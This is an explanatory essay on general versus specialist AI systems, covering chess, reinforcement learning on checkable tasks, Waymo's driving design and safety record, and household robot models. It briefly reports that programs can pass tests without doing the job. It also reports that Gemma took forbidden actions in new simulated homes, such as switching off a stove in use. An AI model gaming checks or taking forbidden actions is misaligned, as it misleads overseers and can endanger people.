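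A transformer trained only on chess has reached grandmaster level, so the architecture isn't what holds language models back. Newer or more capable language models don't always play better, either. In 2023 the computer scientist Mathieu Acher estimated that GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an OpenAI model for continuing text, played at about 1750 when it received the game as a standard list of moves. That is well above Carlsen's guess for o3 two years later. OpenAI has said that it included games by players rated 1800 or higher in GPT-4's training data, so similar data may explain the older model's strength. Training on chess seems to matter more for a model's play than its general capability does.

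However, a general model that can run code can also run Stockfish and play its moves, which makes it exactly as good as Stockfish even if it plays poorly on its own. The Kaggle rules prohibited this in order to measure what the models had learned, but a user who wants the best move has no reason to avoid it. A specialist system can therefore remain more skilled than a general one while becoming a tool that the general system uses.

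### Training on verifiable rewards

Language models have become much better at mathematics than at chess. Exact scoring cannot explain the difference, because chess has it too. A more likely explanation is that developers have put far more training into mathematics and programming, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, the model tries a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

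In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published an influential version in *DeepSeek-R1*. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer's reward *r* is compared with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose two of eight answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the words in the correct answers more probable and the words in the wrong ones less probable. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. DeepSeek applied this method to a model that had learned only to predict text, and the model's score on the AIME, an American mathematics contest,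 rose from 15.6% to 71.0% with one attempt per problem.

This setting has much of what AlphaZero's method needs. The model generates its own training data, a program scores every finished attempt, and the model can make many attempts because they run on a computer. The problems also have to be suitably difficult. AlphaZero could start with random weights because even a game between two random players can have a winner. A string of random words is almost never a proof, so a language model needs its earlier training on human text to succeed occasionally at the start. The method therefore combines the imitation that Sutton criticises with the learning from experience he recommends.

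AlphaZero's tree search has proved harder to transfer. DeepSeek tried it and gave up, partly because text can continue in many more ways than a chess game, and partly because it was hard to train a network to judge an unfinished answer. Its model instead learned to search within its own text, writing long chains of reasoning in which it could check its work and try another approach.

This approach could extend to any subject with a reliable automatic check. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", which would include much of the work of improving AI. But checks can be narrower than the task. A program may pass a set of software tests by returning the expected answers without doing the job. Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement correctly expresses the famous problem. Go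 Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) therefore examined the proof's definitions separately and found that they did match the problem.

### Tasks that nobody can check automatically

Amodei's forecast requires that skills learned on tasks with such checks also improve work without them. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI's Olympiad model wrote proofs several pages long in ordinary language. Such proofs take experts hours to grade, and the mathematician Terence Tao had thought this made training on them impractical. Noam Brown, the poker researcher, by then at OpenAI, said the company had developed new techniques for hard-to-verify tasks. OpenAI also used the same reinforcement learning system to train a model that operates a computer and one that came second in a programming contest. This shows that the training method is general,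 but not that practice at mathematics made a model better at using a computer.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tests this more directly. Maggie Huan and colleagues evaluated more than 20 open models trained to reason, and found that most of those that had become good at mathematics had improved little in other fields. They then trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. Copies trained by reinforcement learning generalised well to other subjects, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some of their general ability. This is good evidence that the training method affects transfer. However, the model was small by current standards, and most of the other tasks, like mathematics, could be scored automatically.

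Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, ran a test much closer to ordinary professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two versions of Claude reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also chose their own output over better work by people, which is a serious weakness when a model has to check its own work.

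The two strongest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, which come mostly from tests with checkable answers. But they differed widely on Epoch's own open-ended tasks, where Astra averaged 65% and Fable 82%. These tasks come from a single organisation, whose staff know its preferences better than any model could from a written brief, so the models may have fallen short of its standard partly because they lacked context.

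These results don't rule out transfer. A score of 82% on varied research and analysis is far beyond any system designed for one task, and AlphaProof could not have attempted the work. The results suggest that general models improve faster on tasks where a program can check the answer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They still expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and the gap can widen while performance on both kinds of task improves.

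LeCun makes the stronger claim that progress on tasks with automatic evaluation does not carry over to tasks that need real-world experiments. Infobae's *Un matemático de Anthropic usó Claude para demostrar la hipótesis de Riemann* (2026) quotes this claim alongside Amodei's prediction that cancer, Alzheimer's and heart disease will be relics of the past within a decade. LeCun's claim seems too strong, because scientists also calculate, program and read, and models have become better at all three. But the leading companies are not relying on transfer alone. Anthropic has set up its own biology laboratory, and in October OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio, a startup whose agents manage drug development. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan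 a wedding.

### Proposals to rely on narrow tools

Some proposals for making AI safer depend on specialist systems remaining competitive. Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), argued that a large collection of services, each focused on a bounded task, could provide everything people want from a superintelligent agent, so nobody would need to build one. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes legal limits on systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and encourages developing powerful AI tools instead. Chess and protein structure prediction support these proposals, since specialists still lead in both. Mathematics is evidence against them, because general models overtook the dedicated provers within about two years of AlphaProof's silver medal. Specialists falling behind is a bigger problem for Drexler's argument, which relies on developers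 choosing specialists because they are good enough. Aguirre's limits could apply even where general systems are better, but people would give up more by keeping to those limits as specialists fell behind in more fields. A general agent that can operate specialist tools makes both proposals harder to carry out, because better tools then make the agent more capable.

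## Driving and robotics as tests in the open world

General models have improved fastest on tasks where a program can check every answer. Nobody has such a check, or an exact simulator, for driving across a city or tidying a stranger's kitchen. AlphaZero's method needs an exact simulator, so it can't simply be run on these tasks, and a car can't safely learn through repeated crashes. Companies that make driverless cars and household robots have made different choices about what to build in and what to leave to training.

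### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose that a certain dangerous situation arises on average once in ten million miles. If these situations arise independently, the chance that a fleet of cars meets at least one in *m* miles is

1 − e^(−m / 10,000,000)

If an event happens on average once every ten million miles, a fleet has a 63% chance of encountering it at least once in ten million miles and a 95% chance in 30 million. One example isn't much to learn from, though. In 30 million miles the fleet would encounter three on average, but there is a 42% chance of fewer. It needs 63 million miles for a 95% chance of at least three.

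Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, estimates that a person drives about 850,000 miles in a lifetime, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Most people would therefore never meet a situation that arises once every 10 million miles. But Americans together drive about three trillion miles a year, so they would meet it about 300,000 times.

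By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, enough to have met a situation that arises once in 10 million miles about 27 times. The variety of rare situations is a harder problem. Suppose there are a thousand kinds, each arising once in a billion miles. Waymo's fleet would have met one of them about 270 times, but about three-quarters of the kinds would still be new to it.

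The same formula applies to testing. To show with 95% confidence that its cars have a certain type of crash less than once in 10 million miles, a company must drive them 30 million miles without one. Strictly, the count restarts with each new version of the software.

### Separate modules and end-to-end training

Early driverless cars used many specialised modules, including separate ones for finding pedestrians, tracking cars and reading traffic lights. Programmers decided what to record about each object, such as a car's speed and whether its turn signal was on. Engineers could test each module separately, but the module that chose the car's path never received information the programmers had left out, such as a pedestrian's glance over the shoulder.

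Tesla and Wayve, a British startup, instead train one large network to turn sensor data directly into driving. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that both companies expect to win because of the bitter lesson. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company used to prefer modules because they were easier to debug, but found that "codifying human values was really difficult". For example, nobody has a formula for how far to cross the centre line to give a cyclist more room.

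Waymo's design lies in between. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three large parts:

- A sensor fusion encoder combines cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) and quickly picks out objects.
- A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes more slowly. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, the lane beside it may be clear, but this model can prompt the car to turn round.
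- A world decoder takes the output of both, predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path.

Training uses errors in the decoder's output to adjust all three parts. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov therefore argues that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, not an architecture. Waymo's engineers chose to represent a scene as a set of objects, but training determines what the system records about each one. Leela's developers made a similar compromise when they gave their chess network a place to store relations between squares without building in how the pieces move.

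A separate validation layer then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) partly agrees with Sutton. The company replaced many small modules with a few large models so that data, "rather than brittle human priors", would determine what is relevant. But it kept the validation layer, all three types of sensor and its detailed maps. The car uses the map as one more input, a kind of memory, which leaves more computing power for whatever has changed.

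Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that purely end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety standard at the scale at which it operates. He also says that its models' perception was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them missing. Tesla relies on cameras alone. The interview includes no figures for either comparison, and Axios points out that strict safety standards would favour the company with the longest testing record.

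The designs may also be more alike than the companies suggest. Wayve's diagram of its system includes a "safety expert sub-system", and Understanding AI expects Wayve to need more parts that engineers can test separately as it prepares for commercial use.

### Structure as a safeguard and as a ceiling

A hypothetical example shows why a separate check is attractive. Suppose the driving network proposes a dangerous path once every 100,000 miles, and the validation layer misses one in 100 such paths. If their errors are independent, a dangerous path gets through once every ten million miles.

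Dividing the system into two parts also makes testing much easier. To support the first figure, engineers need about 300,000 miles without a dangerous proposal. To support the second, they need the validation layer to catch every one of about 300 dangerous paths, which they can create in simulation. Without the division, they would need 30 million miles.

The weakness of this design is that the check is not fully independent of the system that generates the path. In Waymo's design, the world decoder produces both the path and signals that the validation layer uses to check it, so if the sensors or the encoder miss something, the check could miss it too. If path generation and the check always failed together, the check would add nothing, and dangerous paths would get through once every 100,000 miles.

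Advocates of end-to-end training object that structure limits what a system can learn, because no amount of data will recover the facts about a scene that programmers chose to leave out. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepts much of this and told Understanding AI that no list of variables is enough to make a good driver.

This objection is much stronger against hand-written descriptions of objects than against a final check, which restricts what the car may do but still lets the network learn from all the sensor data. A badly written rule does harm in another way, since a car that may never cross a solid line could wait for hours behind a broken-down lorry.

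### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a comparison between its driverless cars and human drivers in the same areas. The figures below run through June 2026 and include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
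| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |

Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate over the same mileage. The human figure for injuries is adjusted upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths alone.

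Infobae reports the objection that the comparison with human drivers includes old cars and distracted drivers, so it may mostly show the benefit of automatic braking. A study of insurance claims that the insurer Swiss Re conducted with Waymo partly answers this. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent models. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research body, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

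These results are strong evidence that a system with many explicit parts, such as Waymo's maps, sensors and checks, can drive much more safely than people on the streets where it operates. They don't show that an end-to-end network would do worse, because they compare Waymo with people, not with another design on the same streets. They also combine many versions of Waymo's software, so they can't show how much any one part contributed.

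### Failures at freeway construction zones

Waymo's comparison excludes freeways because its cars have driven too few miles on them. When Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

On November 5, 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways on November 11, and Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere else. Waymo said the construction incidents involved no injuries or collisions (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

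Waymo already knew about the problem. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company had stopped freeway service in May after similar incidents, recalled about 3,800 cars in June and resumed in July. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* adds that the June recall was for software that failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. Waymo had also recalled cars for passing stopped school buses, and paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets.

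Construction zones are common, but their layouts vary, and a network may treat a new layout as a new situation. A count of miles per event can therefore make the problem look easier than it is. KataGo had the same problem in Go: after it had trained on the known ring of stones, it still lost to new variations.

These failures don't clearly favour either design. Advocates of end-to-end training could argue that rules and maps are least useful when a road has changed, but an end-to-end network would also have to learn from examples what cones and flashing lights mean. A closed lane may be physically clear, like the lane beside a burning vehicle, so a collision check could allow the car to enter it. Waymo added a vision-language model to help with such scenes, but the system still failed in this case.

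### How a language model becomes a robot controller

The problem is harder for household robots, because homes vary even more than roads and have no lane markings or traffic laws. The leading approach is the vision-language-action model, which developers build by further training a model that already handles text and images.

In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) describe such a model from the American startup Physical Intelligence. They started with a vision-language model and converted recorded robot movements into tokens, so the model could learn to predict the next movement as it would the next word. Most of the movement data came from demonstrations, so the model learned mainly by imitation.

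Given a command such as "put away the dishes", the finished model works in two stages:

p(movements, subtask | images, command) = p(subtask | images, command) × p(movements | images, subtask)

It first writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then chooses movements for that subtask. Knowledge from web text and pictures can therefore help with the first stage, even though those sources contain no robot movements.

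Writing out movements token by token is too slow for a robot that needs new commands 50 times a second, so the developers added a smaller network, called an action expert, that produces a whole batch of movements at once. It uses flow matching, the method behind SimpleFold, to turn random noise into movements in ten steps. *MESA* (2026) shows why speed matters. When OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol operated a simulated robot directly in an experiment, it typically needed 13 times as long as the robot's movements took.

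π0.5 has very little built-in knowledge of physics. It sends target positions straight to simple motor controllers, with no separate software for planning a path or detecting collisions.

### Tests in unfamiliar homes

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were absent from its training data, with ten trials per task. The tasks included putting dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket and items in a drawer. The score was roughly the share of steps completed, so putting half the dishes in the sink earned about 50%. The robot succeeded consistently in each home but had persistent trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times.

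To measure how much variety in the training data helps, they also trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, keeping the number of distinct examples the same. Performance in new rooms generally improved with the number of locations. With 104 locations, the model did about as well as one trained in the test rooms.

Only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of π0.5's training showed mobile robots doing housework. The rest included other kinds of robot, laboratory tasks and web data. Removing the data from other robots made π0.5 significantly worse. Removing the web data made no clear difference to the household tasks, but the robot did worse at picking up types of object it had never handled. These tests are better evidence for transfer from broad training than the results in mathematics, because the researchers removed one source of data at a time.

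A later model in the series, π0.7, has about five billion parameters, most of them from Google's open Gemma 3 model. Ai, Amin and colleagues (*π0.7*, 2026) trained it on failed and clumsy attempts as well as good ones, with labels for speed, quality and mistakes. At test time they asked it for the highest quality and no mistakes. In four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms, it followed instructions of three to six steps far better than its predecessors.

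π0.7 also matched specialist versions that Physical Intelligence had trained by reinforcement learning to make espresso, fold laundry and build boxes. But its training data included recordings of those specialists at work. As with SimpleFold and AlphaFold 2, a general system learned partly from the output of more specialised ones, so its success doesn't show that the specialists were unnecessary.

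Ai and colleagues also report that π0.7 folded shirts on a type of robot for which they had no laundry data. It did about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts with that robot. Success on new tasks can depend heavily on the wording of the instructions. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* reprints an interview in which one of the researchers says that an early air fryer experiment succeeded 5% of the time, and that the rate rose to 95% after half an hour spent improving the explanation of the task. Physical Intelligence ran all of these tests itself.

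Simulated homes allow tests on a larger scale, and the results are less encouraging. *RoboCasa365* (2026) describes a model that was tested in ten new simulated kitchens with no further training. Its success rate was 29.6% after training in 5 kitchens, 39.6% after 25 and 44.7% after 2,500. Variety helped, but going from 25 to 2,500 kitchens added only about five percentage points.

*HomeLoop* (2026) tests how well Gemma, a general model, coordinates a robot and smart-home devices. The test paired tasks with ten new simulated homes, giving 174 combinations, each of which a scripted program had completed. Gemma passed 42.0% of them, compared with 60.3% for the same tasks in the main house, so testing in the main house alone would have greatly overstated its ability in new homes.

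### From simulation to real robots

Simulators can give robots far more practice than the real world. To keep a robot from learning habits that work only in the simulator, developers often randomly vary the simulated friction, weights, sizes and lighting during training. A controller that works across all these variations may also work in the real world, as if it were another variation. AlphaFold 3 learned rotational symmetry in a similar way, from randomly rotated molecules.

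In 2019 OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. The real hand completed 60% of attempts that required 15 turns of the cube's faces, but only 20% of the hardest scrambles, which required 26. The network learned only how to move the cube, and a conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn. Walking has transferred more easily. In 2020 Joonho Lee and colleagues trained a controller for a four-legged robot in simulation on rigid ground, and the robot then walked through real mud and snow.

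Walking depends mostly on the robot's own body, which engineers can simulate accurately. But housework involves thousands of objects that bend, spill or stick, and nobody has accurate models of them all.

The gap between simulation and reality also affects models trained on real robots. *MESA* includes a test of three Physical Intelligence models, trained on real robot data, in a simulator that was new to them. They completed between 0.2% and 1.8% of the subtasks. The scores show that the same model can perform very differently in a simulator and in the real world, but they are too low to rank the models and don't measure how well skills transfer from simulation to reality.

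Another way to avoid the problem is to collect human movements with hand-held grippers. *RDT2* (2026) describes a model trained on such recordings, along with pictures and text but no robot data. The model could perform basic tasks on unfamiliar robots, with unfamiliar objects and in new surroundings, though its success rate was not high.

Waymo trains its driving model by reinforcement learning in a simulator where other vehicles react to the car, because traffic in a replayed recording would not. It also uses a separate model to find poor driving on real roads, and creates better alternatives for the driving model to learn from. Waymo says that no amount of simulation can reproduce the range of situations its cars meet when they drive without a human driver. This is close to Javed and Sutton's objection to simulators, although Waymo also has a commercial reason to stress the value of its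 mileage.

### Safeguards for household robots

The argument that built-in structure limits how far a system can improve is stronger for household robots than for cars. Black and colleagues acknowledge that robots with task-specific software, such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner, have long worked in new homes. But that software doesn't readily extend to other chores, and nobody could write a separate program for every object in every house. Physical Intelligence reports that a company using its models to pack orders says the models improve with "data scale rather than engineering hours".

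The case for safeguards is also strong, since a robot that can do more chores can do more kinds of damage. In *HomeLoop*, Gemma took no forbidden actions in the main house but took them in 15 trials in the extra homes. In seven of the eight homes with a cooking task, it switched off the stove while someone was using it. A rule against this would be easy to write, but the researchers had seen no sign in the main house that they needed one.
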